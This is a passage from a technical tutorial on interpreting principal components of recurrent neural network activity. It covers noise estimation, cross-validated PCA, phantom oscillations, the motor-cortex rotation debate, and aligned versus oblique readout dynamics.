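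Newton and Nicola divided the output error into squared bias, which measures how far the average output is from the target, and variance, which measures how much the output changes between cycles. At the fastest learning rate, the lowest variance in any spiking network was 60 times the lowest squared bias. In the rate networks, the lowest squared bias was more than two million times the lowest variance. The rate networks made nearly the same small error on every cycle, while the spiking networks were close to correct on average but varied from cycle to cycle.

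### Splitting a trial into signal and noise

Take one loading vector, the same for all trials, and let $c(k,m,t)$ be the value of its component at time $t$ in trial $m$ of condition $k$. We can write it as a condition mean plus a residual:

$$c(k,m,t) = s(k,t) + e(k,m,t).$$

The signal variance is the variance of $s$ over conditions and times, and the noise variance is the variance of $e$. The signal includes any time course common to all conditions, unless the researcher subtracts it first.

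"Noise" here means activity that does not repeat across trials of the same condition, and it may still affect the network's output. Suppose the evidence in a decision task is exactly balanced, so the network outputs +1 on half the trials and −1 on the rest. The mean output for that condition is zero, so the choice counts entirely as noise. Sorting the trials by choice before averaging makes the choice part of the signal, but the signal then also includes any random fluctuations that influenced the choice.

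### Averaging and split halves

Suppose a component has a signal variance of 4 and a single-trial noise variance of 16. On single trials, the signal accounts for 4/20, or 20%, of its variance. If the noise is independent between trials, averaging $n$ of them divides the noise variance by $n$ and leaves the signal alone, so the signal's share becomes

$$\frac{4}{4 + 16/n}.$$

If the signal variance is 4 and the single-trial noise variance is 16, the signal accounts for 83% of the variance after averaging 20 trials and 96% after averaging 100. The researcher doesn't know these two variances but can calculate them from the total variance, which is 20 on single trials and 4.8 after averaging 20 of them. Averaging 20 trials removes 19/20 of the noise variance, and the total drops by 15.2, so the noise variance is 15.2 / 0.95 = 16. That leaves 4 for the signal.

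Averaging never removes the noise completely, and a PCA of the averages will favour directions in which the leftover noise happens to be large. Comparing two halves of the data avoids counting that leftover as signal. Divide the 20 trials of each condition into two sets of ten, average within each set, and project both averages onto the same loading vector. The two projections are $s + e_1$ and $s + e_2$. Since the residuals are independent of each other and of the signal, their products average out, and

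$$\text{cov}(s + e_1,\; s + e_2) = \text{var}(s) = 4.$$

Each half has a variance of 4 + 16/10 = 5.6, so the correlation between the halves is 4/5.6, or about 0.71. For a component with no signal, the covariance scatters around zero and is often negative. A negative estimate is a sign that the component has too little signal to measure with the available trials.

The loading vectors need the same care, because PCA fits them partly to the noise. In *High-dimensional geometry of population responses in visual cortex*, Stringer and colleagues (2019) addressed this with cross-validated PCA. They recorded about 10,000 neurons in mice that saw 2,800 images, each shown twice. The method computes the loading vectors from the first set of responses, projects both sets onto them, and uses the covariance between the two projections to estimate the stimulus-related variance. It doesn't use the second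 set to choose the loading vectors, so noise in that set cannot inflate the estimate.

The signal variance of the $n$th component fell roughly as $1/n$. If this rule held exactly over 1,000 components, the first ten would account for only 39% of the signal variance, so most of the repeatable activity would lie in smaller components. The exact rate of decline is harder to establish. *Revisiting the high-dimensional geometry of population responses in the visual cortex* develops other estimators for the same mouse data and stresses how difficult the rate is to estimate when there are more neurons than trials.

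Researchers have since used cross-validated PCA on other data, including the calcium recordings in *Network dynamics underlying OFF responses in the auditory cortex* (2021). *Optimal Input Representation in Neural Systems at the Edge of Chaos* (2021) applied it to artificial recurrent networks with random internal connections, after adding white noise inside the activation function to imitate trial-to-trial variability. Trials of an artificial network are easy to generate, so a researcher can use three separate sets. Using one set to determine the loading vectors and the other two to compute the covariance removes the small bias that remains when one set is used for both.

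### How large a component of pure noise can be

When there are no repeated trials, random matrix theory offers a rough check. Suppose $N$ units carry nothing but independent noise of variance $\sigma^2$, and the table contains $R$ independent rows. Every direction has the same true variance, but PCA looks for the direction with the most variance in this particular sample. According to the Marchenko–Pastur law, the largest component will have a variance of about

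$$\lambda_{\max} \approx \sigma^2\left(1 + \sqrt{N/R}\right)^2.$$

For 100 units, 400 rows and independent noise of variance 1, the ceiling on the variance of a noise component is (1 + 0.5)² = 2.25. The smallest component has a variance of about (1 − 0.5)² = 0.25, so the variances differ ninefold even without any structure. A component well above 2.25 is unlikely to be independent noise. However, a real component rises above the ceiling only if its true variance, including noise, exceeds 1.5, so one with a true variance of 1.3 would be lost among the noise. More rows help by lowering the ceiling, which falls to 1.21 with 10,000 rows.

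Successive states of a recurrent network are not independent rows. Zhao, Pasek and Nemenman (2026), in *Random neural networks match observed dimensionality of neural population recordings*, point out that activity yields roughly one independent sample per autocorrelation time, which they define as

$$\tau_C = \int \left(\frac{C(\Delta)}{C(0)}\right)^2 d\Delta,$$

where $C(\Delta)$ is the covariance between the activity at two moments separated by $\Delta$. If the 400 rows are 1 millisecond apart and $\tau_C$ is 20 milliseconds, they contain about 20 independent samples. Putting 20 into the formula raises the ceiling from 2.25 to about 10.5. That figure is only approximate, but a researcher who used 2.25 would accept many components of pure noise. Economists have the same problem with prices and other slowly changing series. Gonzalo and Pitarakis (2020), in *Spurious Relationships in High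 Dimensional Systems with Strong or Mild Persistence*, studied how persistence distorts the eigenvalues of large covariance matrices and found that the resulting spurious relationships are a serious problem.

It is usually better to measure how much variance a component can capture by chance than to calculate it. The researcher shifts each unit's time course by a different random amount, wrapping the end around to the beginning, and repeats the PCA. This preserves each unit's variance and smoothness but removes the timing relations between units. The largest variance captured by any component over many such shifts gives a ceiling for the dataset.

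### Why an elbow does not divide signal from noise

Many variance curves rise steeply over a few components and then flatten. It is tempting to treat the components before this elbow as signal and the rest as noise. But the ceiling above applies to noise that is independent between units, and a recurrent network does not keep its noise independent. Consider one direction of a linear network, along which the state $y$ excites itself with strength $g$:

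$$\tau \frac{dy}{dt} = -y + g\,y + \text{noise}.$$

The noise variance along this direction is proportional to $1/(1-g)$, so with $g = 0.9$ it is ten times as large as with no feedback. A memory along the direction also lasts ten times as long, which is why a network that accumulates evidence needs such a direction. The feedback therefore both preserves the signal and accumulates noise, and both appear in the leading component. A network with one strong feedback direction would show an elbow even if it received only noise.

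Feedback can also do the opposite and suppress activity along a dominant pattern. In *High-dimensional dynamics in low-dimensional networks* (2025), Wan and Rosenbaum simulated a linear network with random connections plus one dominant pattern of strength −10. When the network received smoothly varying noise in all directions, activity along the dominant pattern had 132 times less variance than activity along a random direction, and the dominant pattern was the smallest principal component. This suppression requires strong connections and activity near a stable fixed point. If the units that send a pattern's signal and the units that receive it form unrelated patterns, the network instead amplifies the noise into a few large components. Trained networks can also suppress noise along the readout.

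At the other end of the curve, small components can be entirely repeatable. In a noise-free network that starts from a fixed state, all of them are, down to rounding error. Brain recordings provide less extreme cases. *Universal scale-free representations in human visual cortex* (2025) argues that understanding the sensory code requires looking beyond its leading dimensions. In *Dimensionality reduction beyond neural subspaces with slice tensor component analysis*, Pellegrino, Stein and Cayco-Gajic (2024) tried to predict a monkey's hand movements on single trials from 182 neurons in motor and premotor cortex. The predictions became worse when they first compressed the activity to 12 components with a relative of PCA that allows only non-negative values, which suggests that the discarded activity contained information about the movement.

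### What happens when learning filters out small components

FORCE learning itself favours large components, and its speed determines how strongly. Newton and Nicola derived the effect by treating the activity as fixed and finding the readout that balances output error against the size of the weights. Compared with a readout that minimises error alone, the contribution of component $k$ is multiplied by

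$$\frac{M\lambda_k}{M\lambda_k + \alpha}.$$

As in the earlier formula for the learning rate, $\lambda_k$ is the variance, $M$ is the number of updates and $\alpha$ is a constant, with a large $\alpha$ meaning slow learning. With 1,000 updates and $\alpha = 10$, a component with a variance of 1 keeps 99% of its contribution, one with a variance of 0.01 keeps half, and one with a variance of 0.0001 keeps 1%. Newton and Nicola call this a low-pass filter on the components because it passes those at the top of the ranking and blocks those further down.

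Whether the filter is useful depends on what the small components contain. The two kinds of network make a good comparison, because they began with identical connections:

| Lowest error on the 5 Hz sine wave | Fastest learning | Slowest learning |
|---|---|---|
| Spiking networks | 1.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.0 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Rate networks | 1.2 × 10⁻⁸ | 9.8 × 10⁻⁷ |

Filtering barely raised the spiking networks' error, as expected if their small components were mostly noise. In the rate networks, it raised the lowest error about 80-fold, so their small components probably carried activity that the readout could use. Slow learning also leaves the readout weights smaller and perhaps less fully trained, so the filter may not explain the whole increase.

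With slow learning, the readout weights of the two kinds of network also became similar, with correlations between 0.61 and 0.87 in the best-matched pairs for three tasks. The researchers could often swap the weights and still get the right output. After fast learning, the rate networks usually still worked with weights from spiking networks, but the spiking networks often failed with weights from rate networks. A readout that depends on finely tuned small components works only if those components are reliable.

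### Noise in the input, the network and the recording

Methods that keep only a few components remove noise based on its shape, regardless of whether it repeats. How well this works depends on where the noise enters. Pellegrino and colleagues tested this with slice tensor component analysis (sliceTCA), which treats the data as a block of units by times by trials. PCA of stacked trials fits fixed patterns across units whose time courses can differ between trials. SliceTCA fits these together with fixed time courses whose patterns across units can change between trials, and whole sequences of activity that vary in strength between trials.

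They applied SliceTCA to a linear recurrent network that combined sequences specific to each condition with a few inputs common to all conditions. SliceTCA removed noise added to the recorded activity almost as well as possible, because that noise spread over all units and did not fit into a few components. It also handled noise inside the network well, but began to fit it when the noise was strong. It kept all the noise in the inputs, because such noise can push the activity only along the few directions through which the inputs arrive, and so looks just like a low-dimensional signal.

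A researcher who reads an artificial network's activity directly from memory has no recording noise, but the other two kinds of noise are harder to remove. Because the researcher controls the random numbers, they can repeat each trial with the same input noise and new internal noise to measure how much of the variance arises inside the network. The remaining trial-to-trial variance comes from the input, and the network may be responding to it as it was trained to.

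### Low dimensionality from a short recording

Once the noise is accounted for, a small number of components can still look like evidence of a special mechanism. Zhao and colleagues asked how few components one should expect from a network with random connections. They measured dimensionality by the participation ratio, here written as a number of dimensions:

$$D = \frac{(\lambda_1 + \lambda_2 + \dots + \lambda_N)^2}{\lambda_1^2 + \lambda_2^2 + \dots + \lambda_N^2}.$$

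Ten components of equal variance give $D = 10$, while two components with 80% and 20% of the variance give 1.47. A recording of length $T$ can reveal only the directions that the state visits in that time. For recordings much longer than the autocorrelation time, the results of Zhao and colleagues amount to

$$\frac{1}{D_T} \approx \frac{1}{D_\infty} + \frac{\tau_C}{T},$$

where $D_\infty$ is the dimensionality of an endless recording. A monkey's reach lasts about a second, and cortical activity has an autocorrelation time of around 100 milliseconds, so $T/\tau_C$ is about 10. A network with 50 dimensions would then appear to have 8.3, and one with 500 would appear to have 9.8. The short recording hides almost all of the tenfold difference.

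Zhao and colleagues compared their theory, for networks of 800 randomly connected units with constant random inputs, with recordings from monkeys reaching in eight directions. For windows longer than the autocorrelation time, the networks' dimensionality could be as low as that of the recordings. The model did not fit shorter windows, which the researchers attribute to single-neuron details it omits. The agreement is weak evidence that motor cortex is randomly connected, because the possible values of dimensionality covered a range of only about three and independent neurons would have given nearly the same result. But it shows that low dimensionality in a recording of this length is not evidence of specially organised connections.

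The task also limits the dimensionality of the activity. According to an essay in The Transmitter, a neuroscience publication, low dimensionality is probably to be expected when laboratory tasks and stimuli are so constrained. Trained networks usually perform the same kind of task, so a network given only two conditions, each with a brief response, has little opportunity to show higher-dimensional activity.

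Zhao and colleagues recommend reporting the autocorrelation time and the dimensionality for several window lengths. They also propose measurements that depend more on the connections. In their random networks, strengthening a constant input first raised the long-run dimensionality by about 50% and then lowered it. Two different inputs could also produce similar average activity but fluctuations around it in quite different directions. A trained network that departed from these patterns would show structure that random connections do not explain. These tests suit artificial networks especially well because a researcher can hold the input constant for as long as needed.

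### Phantom oscillations

The time courses can be misleading too. Shinn (2023), in *Phantom oscillations in principal component analysis*, showed that PCA can return oscillating components from data that contain no oscillation. Two common properties are enough to cause this: smoothness in time, and a response that appears in different units at different delays.

Each entry of the matrix $XX^T$ compares the whole population's activity at two times. Substituting $X = USV^T$ gives $XX^T = US^2U^T$, so the eigenvectors of this matrix are the temporal components, apart from their scale. If the similarity between two moments depends only on the time between them, these eigenvectors are approximately sine and cosine waves. Smooth activity changes little between neighbouring moments, so the slowest waves account for the most variance and come first.

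A random walk is a simple example. Let each of many units start at zero and add an independent random number at every step. No unit oscillates or has any relation to another, yet Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, found that the components trace the smooth curves one gets by plotting one sinusoid against another. For a long walk of length $T$,

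$$c_k(t) \propto \cos\left(\frac{\pi k t}{T}\right), \qquad \text{share of variance} \approx \frac{6}{\pi^2 k^2}.$$

The first three components account for about 61%, 15% and 7% of the variance. Together they pass the common 80% threshold, regardless of the number of units. Plotting the second component against the first gives an arch, because $\cos 2\theta = 2\cos^2\theta - 1$. This arch could easily be mistaken for a path that the network follows through an intermediate stage of its computation.

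Shinn found that ordinary cross-validation does not detect phantom oscillations. If one half of the data is smooth, the other half is too, and PCA produces the same waves from both. In a noise-free network, a phantom oscillation would have a signal share of 100%. In *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best*, Dyer and Kording (2023) conclude more generally that PCA optimises a particular statistical property of the data, and that the result need not match the most intuitive explanation.

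Changing the length of the recording is a simple way to check whether an oscillation is real. The waves in the formula above stretch to fit the window, so halving $T$ halves their periods, while a real oscillation keeps its period. A real oscillation should also be visible in the activity of individual units or in the output, as it is in networks trained to produce sine waves.

### The dispute over rotations

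The best-known argument about such patterns concerns motor cortex. Churchland and colleagues (2012), in *Neural population dynamics during reaching*, reduced the activity of neurons in reaching monkeys to six principal components and then fitted the equation

$$\frac{d\mathbf{y}}{dt} = A\mathbf{y}, \qquad A^T = -A.$$

The condition on $A$ makes $\mathbf{y} \cdot A\mathbf{y}$ zero, so the fitted velocity is always at right angles to the state and the state can only rotate. Churchland and colleagues' method, jPCA, displays the planes in which this rotation is strongest. The state rotated in the same direction in every condition, even for opposite reaches. They concluded that motor cortex acts as a dynamical system, in which the current state drives the next one, rather than as a set of neurons that each represent some feature of the movement.

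*Analysis of neuronal ensemble activity reveals the pitfalls and shortcomings of rotation dynamics* (Lebedev, Ossadtchi and colleagues, 2019) reanalysed these data, which covered 218 neurons and 108 conditions, and found that the neurons reached their peak activity in roughly the same order in every condition. A consistent order is enough to produce a rotation, just as two units that follow a sine and a cosine trace a circle. Shuffling the conditions separately for each neuron removed the relations between neurons specific to any one condition, but the paths of the leading components remained curved.

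They also simulated 218 neurons that resembled motor cortex only in firing in sequence. Each neuron produced a single bump of activity, one millisecond after the neuron before it, with a random height in each condition. jPCA produced circles when the bumps began at different times in different groups of conditions, but not when all the neurons peaked together. In another test, ordinary regression turned the monkey data into a figure of eight and predicted that shape in conditions left out of the fit, but this doesn't show that motor cortex computes figures of eight.

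Much of the disagreement concerns a preliminary step. By default, jPCA subtracts the response common to all conditions. This removed the sequence from the simulation when it was nearly the same in every condition, and jPCA then returned only noise. Lebedev and colleagues consider the subtraction arbitrary, and they recovered the circles by starting the sequence later in some conditions. If one half of the conditions follows $f(t)$ and the other half $f(t-\delta)$, the subtraction leaves

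$$\pm\tfrac{1}{2}\,[\,f(t) - f(t-\delta)\,],$$

which is itself a sequence across the neurons and therefore rotates. Churchland and colleagues had a reason for the subtraction, however. A rotation shared by all conditions gives only one view of the process, and many explanations can fit a single curve. It is harder to explain why many different paths should obey the same equation.

The defenders' main reply came before this criticism. Elsayed and Cunningham (2017), in *Structure in neural population recordings*, asked whether the rotations were a by-product of simpler features, which Li, in *In search of real dynamical behavior of neural circuits*, lists as the tuning of single neurons, the correlation of firing rates over time and the correlations between neurons. Elsayed and Cunningham generated random surrogate data that shared these features with the recordings and analyzed both in the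 same way. The motor cortex data followed the rotational equation more closely than the surrogates did. *Neural ensemble dynamics in dorsal motor cortex during speech* (2019) used the same control on recordings from people with paralysis, to guard against finding rotations by chance in complex data.

Other comparisons favour the dynamical view. Michaels and colleagues found that a dynamical system explained recorded activity better than a tuning model, even though the tuning model included a sequence. *Tensor Analysis Reveals Distinct Population Structure* (2016) tested whether population activity is described more simply by patterns across neurons or across conditions. Motor cortex activity was simpler across conditions, and among existing models only the dynamical ones reproduced this.

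These results answer part of the objection. The surrogates show that smoothness and correlation do not account for the rotations. But the surrogates do not preserve the order in which neurons peak, so a genuine sequence would probably also rotate more than its surrogates, whatever caused it. It could come from connections within motor cortex, from inputs that arrive in order, or from both. *Rotational dynamics in motor cortex are consistent with a feedback controller* (2021) adds another possibility, a circuit that corrects the movement using signals from the limb. A rotation is therefore a reasonable description of motor cortex activity, but it does not identify the mechanism. In an artificial network, a researcher can distinguish between these causes by cutting the inputs or the connections.

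### Which baselines to run

Each of these false leads calls for a comparison that keeps the suspected cause and removes the structure of interest:

| Baseline | What it keeps | What it removes |
|---|---|---|
| Shift each unit in time by a random amount | Each unit's variance and smoothness | Timing relations between units |
| Shuffle conditions separately for each unit | Any order of activation common to all conditions | Relations between units specific to a condition |
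| Surrogates with matched covariances | Covariances across units, across times and across conditions | Interactions among the three |
| Untrained network | Architecture, inputs and noise | The effects of training |

The researcher should run the full analysis on every baseline, including component selection and any mean subtraction, and repeat the random baselines many times. The feedback-controller study used 1,000 surrogate datasets. The number of units also affects the result. In the same study, rotations that were significant in the full neural population stopped being significant when the researchers reduced it to match their smaller set of muscle and movement signals. Researchers therefore need to match population sizes before comparing populations, and a non-significant result from a few units is not evidence that a pattern is absent.

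A trained network can be compared with its untrained version, a baseline that brain researchers cannot run. The untrained network should have the weights that the trained one started with, and both should be run with the same inputs, noise, conditions and trial length. Activity can be low-dimensional before training, so only the difference between the two networks is evidence of learning. Training often changes both the overall strength of the connections and their arrangement. Randomly rearranging the trained weights keeps their strengths and tests the arrangement separately, provided the rearranged network remains active and stable.

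Whether Sussillo and Abbott's eight components are evidence of learning depends on which untrained network they are compared with. Running on its own, their untrained network would probably need many more than eight components to describe its activity. But if a researcher fed the target output directly into its feedback loop, the units would receive the same signals as after training, because training left the internal connections unchanged. Once the effects of its starting state had faded, this network should have the same components as the trained one, so the low number would not be evidence of learning.

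## Finding which components produce the output

A component's contribution to the output depends on both its variance and the readout weights. In an artificial network, the researcher knows the readout weights, so they can calculate each contribution with a few lines of algebra.

### Each component's share of the output

Apart from a constant offset, the output is the centred table of activities times the readout weights, $\mathbf{z} = X\mathbf{w}$. With the decomposition $X = USV^T$, this becomes

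$$\mathbf{z} = USV^T\mathbf{w} = \sum_k s_k\,(\mathbf{v}_k\cdot\mathbf{w})\,\mathbf{u}_k,$$

where $\mathbf{u}_k$ is column $k$ of $U$ and $\mathbf{v}_k\cdot\mathbf{w}$ is how strongly the readout picks up component $k$. Because the columns of $U$ have length 1 and are at right angles to one another, the squared length of the sum is the sum of the squared lengths of its terms. Component $k$ therefore accounts for this share of the output variance:

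$$q_k = \frac{s_k^2\,(\mathbf{v}_k\cdot\mathbf{w})^2}{\sum_j s_j^2\,(\mathbf{v}_j\cdot\mathbf{w})^2}.$$

The variance curve is the running sum of the $s_k^2$ alone, while the output curve is the running sum of the $q_k$. The output curve's height at $D$ is the R squared of the output rebuilt from the first $D$ components. A component with 1% of another's variance contributes just as much to the output if its readout weight is ten times as large. The variance curve doesn't include the readout weights, so the output curve should be plotted beside it.

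Many researchers get the output curve by regressing the output on the first $D$ components instead of using $\mathbf{w}$. With ordinary least squares and no noise, the result is the same, because the components are uncorrelated and the fitted weight of each is again $\mathbf{v}_k\cdot\mathbf{w}$. The shares hold only over the whole table, because within a single condition two components can be correlated and their contributions can partly cancel.

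If a network has several outputs, each needs its own curve. When one output has nine times the variance of another, a pooled curve can reach 90% on components that contribute nothing to the smaller output. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a non-recurrent network that learned to classify two features of its input, one simple and one highly nonlinear. It classified both perfectly on new inputs, using a linear readout of the same layer for each. But the simple feature explained over 50% of that layer's variance and the nonlinear one only about 5%, and the leading components showed clear clusters only for the simple feature. Training the network on the nonlinear feature first narrowed the gap, so the order of learning is part of the cause.

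The variance curve can also fail to show what training changes. *Dynamics of learning to integrate in linear recurrent neural networks* (2025) analyses networks that start with very weak connections. Their activity lies almost entirely along one direction both before and after learning, so one component accounts for nearly all the variance in both cases. The paper shows that learning changes this direction from that of the input weights to one that the learned connections favour.

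### When the largest component contributes nothing

The three units $4a+b$, $4a-2b$ and $2a+2b$ have a first component with 80% of the variance, which follows $a$, and a second with 20%, which follows $b$. The same activity can feed different readouts:

| Readout weights | Output | Share from component 1 | Share from component 2 | Length of $\mathbf{w}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2, 1)/18 | $a$ | 100% | 0% | 0.17 |
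| (4, −2, 5)/18 | $a + b$ | 50% | 50% | 0.37 |
| (1, −2, 2)/9 | $b$ | 0% | 100% | 0.33 |

Taking the product with each loading vector confirms the last row. For $\mathbf{v}_1 = (2,2,1)/3$ the product is (2 − 4 + 2)/27 = 0, and for $\mathbf{v}_2 = (1,-2,2)/3$ it is (1 + 4 + 4)/27 = 1/3. The second time course is $3b$, so the output is $b$. A researcher who followed the common rule of keeping 80% of the variance would stop after one component and discard the entire output.

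The two-unit switching example gives a similar result without anyone choosing the readout to make the point. With stimuli of −1, 0 and 1 in both tasks, each unit has a mean of 0.5. After centring, each unit's sum of squares is 3.5 and the sum of their products is −1.5. The two components are the difference and the sum of the units:

| Component | Sum of squares | Share of variance | $\mathbf{v}_k\cdot\mathbf{w}$ | Share of output |
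|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(r_1 - r_2)/\sqrt{2}$ | 3.5 + 1.5 = 5 | 71.4% | 0 | 0% |
| $(r_1 + r_2)/\sqrt{2}$ | 3.5 − 1.5 = 2 | 28.6% | $\sqrt{2}$ | 100% |

The first component marks the task, and the second matches the output except for scale and a constant offset. A plot of the first component alone would separate the tasks very clearly but would not show the output.

In the three-unit table, the readout that returns $b$ is twice as long as the one that returns $a$. The second component has half the standard deviation of the first, so it takes twice the weight to produce an output of the same size. The size of the readout weights is therefore a clue to which components a network uses.

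### Small and large readout weights

Schuessler, Mastrogiuseppe and colleagues (2023), in *Aligned and oblique dynamics in recurrent neural networks*, turned this clue into an experiment. They call a network's dynamics aligned if the readout lies along the largest components, and oblique if it is nearly at right angles to them, in which case smaller components usually carry the output. Their readout adds up $\mathbf{x}$ rather than $\mathbf{r}$, so their PCA uses $\mathbf{x}$ too. They write a single output as

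$$z(t) = \rho(t)\,\lVert\mathbf{w}\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf{x}(t)\rVert,$$

where the double bars denote length and $\rho$ is the cosine of the angle between the readout and the state. For a whole table the corresponding number is $\rho = \lVert X\mathbf{w}\rVert / (\lVert\mathbf{w}\rVert\,\lVert X\rVert)$, and its square is the share of the activity variance that lies along the readout direction. In the three-unit example $\rho^2$ is 0.8 for the readout that returns $a$ and 0.2 for the one that returns $b$.

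Suppose a network of 256 units must produce an output of about 1. If each unit's activity is about 1, the state has a length of 16. With a readout of length 1/16, $\rho$ must be about 1, so the readout has to point in the direction the activity mostly moves. If the readout instead has length 1, $\rho$ must be about 1/16, which puts the readout at an angle of about 86 degrees to the activity. Schuessler and colleagues compared these two sizes by starting the readout at a length of about $1/\sqrt{N}$ in some networks and about 1 in others.

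In networks of 512 units trained on five tasks, with all weights free to change, readouts that started small grew somewhat during training but stayed far smaller than those that started large. Schuessler and colleagues leave this largely unexplained, though they point out that changing the internal connections is enough to solve the tasks. They also warn that standard software defaults to large initial readout weights. A researcher who keeps this default will therefore tend to get an oblique network, or an unstable one if training includes no noise.

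### Why the activity can't stay small

A large readout doesn't have to be oblique. With a readout of length 1, a state of length 1 aligned with it would also give an output of 1, and each of the 256 units would need an activity of only about 1/16. Schuessler and colleagues found such solutions when they trained 512-unit networks with large readouts, without noise, to produce two cycles of a sine wave. Networks whose activity initially died away learned to sustain a tiny oscillation, with unit activities of the order of $1/\sqrt{512}$, or 0.04. In networks that started out chaotic, training changed the activity only slightly, and the output followed the sine wave for the two trained cycles and then diverged from it.

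The tiny oscillation is fragile because of the way a network sustains activity. Positive feedback has to replace what the units lose through decay. For a steady state, the strength of the feedback loop, $\lambda$, times the average slope of the tanh must equal 1. If the unit activities have a standard deviation of $\sigma_x$, the average slope is about $1 - \sigma_x^2$ when $\sigma_x$ is small, so

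$$\lambda \approx 1 + \sigma_x^2.$$

Activity of size 0.04 thus requires a loop strength of only about 1.002. If noise gives every unit fluctuations with a standard deviation of 0.2, it pushes the units onto flatter parts of the tanh, and the average slope falls to about 0.96. A loop then needs a strength of at least 1.04 to sustain activity, so with 1.002 the activity dies away and leaves only noise. This calculation is for a steady state rather than an oscillation, but noise of this size did destroy the rotation in the simulations. The solutions built on chaos fail under noise because chaos magnifies every disturbance.

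When Schuessler and colleagues added noise during training, both kinds of solution disappeared. Their theory describes how this happens in a simpler task, where the network holds one of two constant outputs. As learning strengthens the positive feedback, the activity moves away from the fragile threshold and grows. With a large readout, the output would grow too, so the activity has to turn away from the readout direction.

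The argument holds only when the network has noise and generates its own activity. In a linear network driven by a constant input, Schuessler and colleagues found that training suppressed noise along the readout but did not produce oblique dynamics. Some differences between the two regimes were also weaker in networks that started with small internal connections.

### One task, two kinds of activity

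The main demonstration is an abstract version of a cycling task for monkeys. Two outputs trace a circle, and a pulse at the start of the trial determines whether they go round clockwise or anticlockwise. The targets are $\sin(\pm 2\pi ft)$ and $\cos(2\pi ft)$, so reversing the direction flips the sign of the sine and leaves the cosine alone. Schuessler and colleagues trained two example networks of 256 units, changing only the internal connections:

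| | Small readout (aligned) | Large readout (oblique) |
|---|---|---|
| Components for 90% of the activity variance | 4 | 5 |
| R squared of the output from two components | 0.99 | 0.005 |
| Components for an output R squared above 0.9 | 2 | 8 |

The two networks would have looked nearly alike from their variance curves alone. Eight components were also enough to rebuild the output of Sussillo and Abbott's network, but that result mattered because eight is so few, while the important finding here is how little the first two contribute. The pattern held in the other four tasks: remembering the last pulse on each of three channels, deciding by context, comparing two pulses across a delay, and producing sine waves of different frequencies. Large readouts somewhat increased the number of components needed for the activity, and increased the number needed for the output much more.

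In the aligned network, the two directions of cycling appear as opposite rotations in the plane of the first two components, as they do in the output. In the oblique network, the state rotates the same way in that plane for both cycling directions, even though the outputs rotate in opposite ways. Its opposite rotations appear only in smaller components. The aligned network, conversely, has some rotation in a shared direction in its smaller components.

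The shared rotation can explain only part of why two components fail to rebuild the output, although Schuessler and colleagues give it as the reason. Suppose the state traced the same circle in the same direction in both conditions, at the frequency of the output. A linear readout could reproduce the cosine output, which both conditions share, but not the sine output, so the R squared would be 0.5. Starting one of the circles at a different point would change how well each output could be matched, but the average would still be 0.5. An R squared of 0.005 suggests that the leading components also move mostly at other frequencies. This fits the frequency analysis of several networks, in which the leading components of some oblique networks had a lot of power away from the target frequency.

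### Why oblique networks differ from one another

The activity can be split into a large leading part, along the first few components, and a small trailing part along the rest:

$$z = \lVert\mathbf{w}\rVert\,\big(\rho_{\text{lead}}\lVert\mathbf{x}_{\text{lead}}\rVert + \rho_{\text{trail}}\lVert\mathbf{x}_{\text{trail}}\rVert\big).$$

Suppose the leading part has length 16 and the trailing part has length 1. With a readout of length 1/16, the trailing part can add at most 1/16 to the output, so the leading part must produce most of it. With a readout of length 1, the leading part can produce an output of 1 if $\rho_{\text{lead}}$ is 1/16, or the trailing part can produce it alone if $\rho_{\text{trail}}$ is 1. In the second case, the task hardly constrains the leading components, so they can keep whatever patterns came from the random starting weights or from learning.

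So a small $\rho$ does not show which components produce the output. In the three-unit example, activity along the direction (2, −1, −2)/3 is always zero, so adding that vector to the readout (2, 2, 1)/18 leaves the output at exactly $a$. The readout becomes (14, −4, −11)/18, about six times as long as before, and $\rho$ falls from 0.89 to 0.15. The largest component still produces 100% of the output. Only the output curve distinguishes this case from one in which the small components produce the output.

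Because their leading components are free to vary, oblique networks should differ from one another more than aligned ones do. Schuessler and colleagues tested this by rotating one network's states to match another's as closely as possible and measuring the remaining angle between them. Oblique networks were more dissimilar than aligned ones on every task. On the cycling task, three aligned networks traced nearly the same paths apart from a rotation, while three oblique networks traced visibly different ones. The gap was largest on the task with three memory channels, but there the oblique solutions mostly just looked noisier, so greater dissimilarity does not always indicate a different mechanism. The comparison also included only five networks per task and readout size.

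This limits what a researcher can conclude from one network. A description of the first two or three components of a single oblique network may not fit another network trained from different starting weights, even though both perform the task equally well.

### Pushing the state and suppressing noise

A network can still need a component whose output share is zero. Schuessler and colleagues pushed the state of each cycling network at a single moment, by the same distance along either the readout or a leading component, and then let the network run. A push along the leading component permanently shifted the timing of the wave in both networks. A push along the readout had a visible lasting effect only in the aligned network. In the oblique network, it made the output jump much further at first, but the output then returned to the same wave.

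To measure the lasting effect, they ignored the first five time units after the push and compared the later errors. Across all five tasks, readout pushes did about as much damage as pushes along the two largest components in aligned networks, and much less in oblique ones. They attribute this to positive feedback along the largest components, which keeps the activity going. In an oblique network, these components can be essential for producing the output while contributing almost nothing to it directly.

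The large readout also magnifies any noise along its own direction. Oblique networks counter this by developing a negative feedback loop along the readout. In a linear network, noise variance along a direction with feedback strength $g$ is proportional to $1/(1-g)$, so a negative loop with $g = -5$ cuts the variance to a sixth of its value without feedback. But the loop grows slowly. In the linear theory of Schuessler and colleagues, the variance eventually falls as the inverse cube root of the number of updates, so halving it takes eight times as much training. The average output becomes correct much earlier, so a researcher who stops training once the average looks right may analyse a network that has not yet learned to suppress its noise.

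They checked for the loop by subtracting each condition's average activity and measuring the remaining variance along different directions. In aligned networks, this variance was larger along the readout than along random directions, since the feedback that sustains the activity also amplifies noise. In oblique networks, the variance along the readout was smaller than along random directions on every task. *A theory of noisy linear recurrent neural network learning dynamics* (2026) treats a related case where some directions of state space are noisier than others, and finds that the learned weights grow more slowly along the noisier ones.

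This test also provides a second check on the regime. If the leading components contribute little to the output and the noise along the readout is unusually weak, the network is very probably oblique.

### Is motor cortex aligned or oblique?

The cycling task comes from an experiment by Russo and colleagues, who found that the leading components of monkey motor cortex rotated the same way for both cycling directions, although the muscle activity did not. This resembles the oblique network. Schuessler and colleagues looked for the two regimes more widely by analysing several public datasets, with hand, finger or cursor velocity as the output. They computed $\rho$ and the ratio of the number of components needed for 90% of the achievable output fit to the number needed for 90% of the activity variance.

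| Recordings | $\rho$ | Ratio of components, output to activity |
|---|---|---|
| Cycling, two monkeys | 0.04–0.07 | 0.7–0.8 |
| Reaching to random targets or through a maze | 0.13 | 0.4–0.5 |
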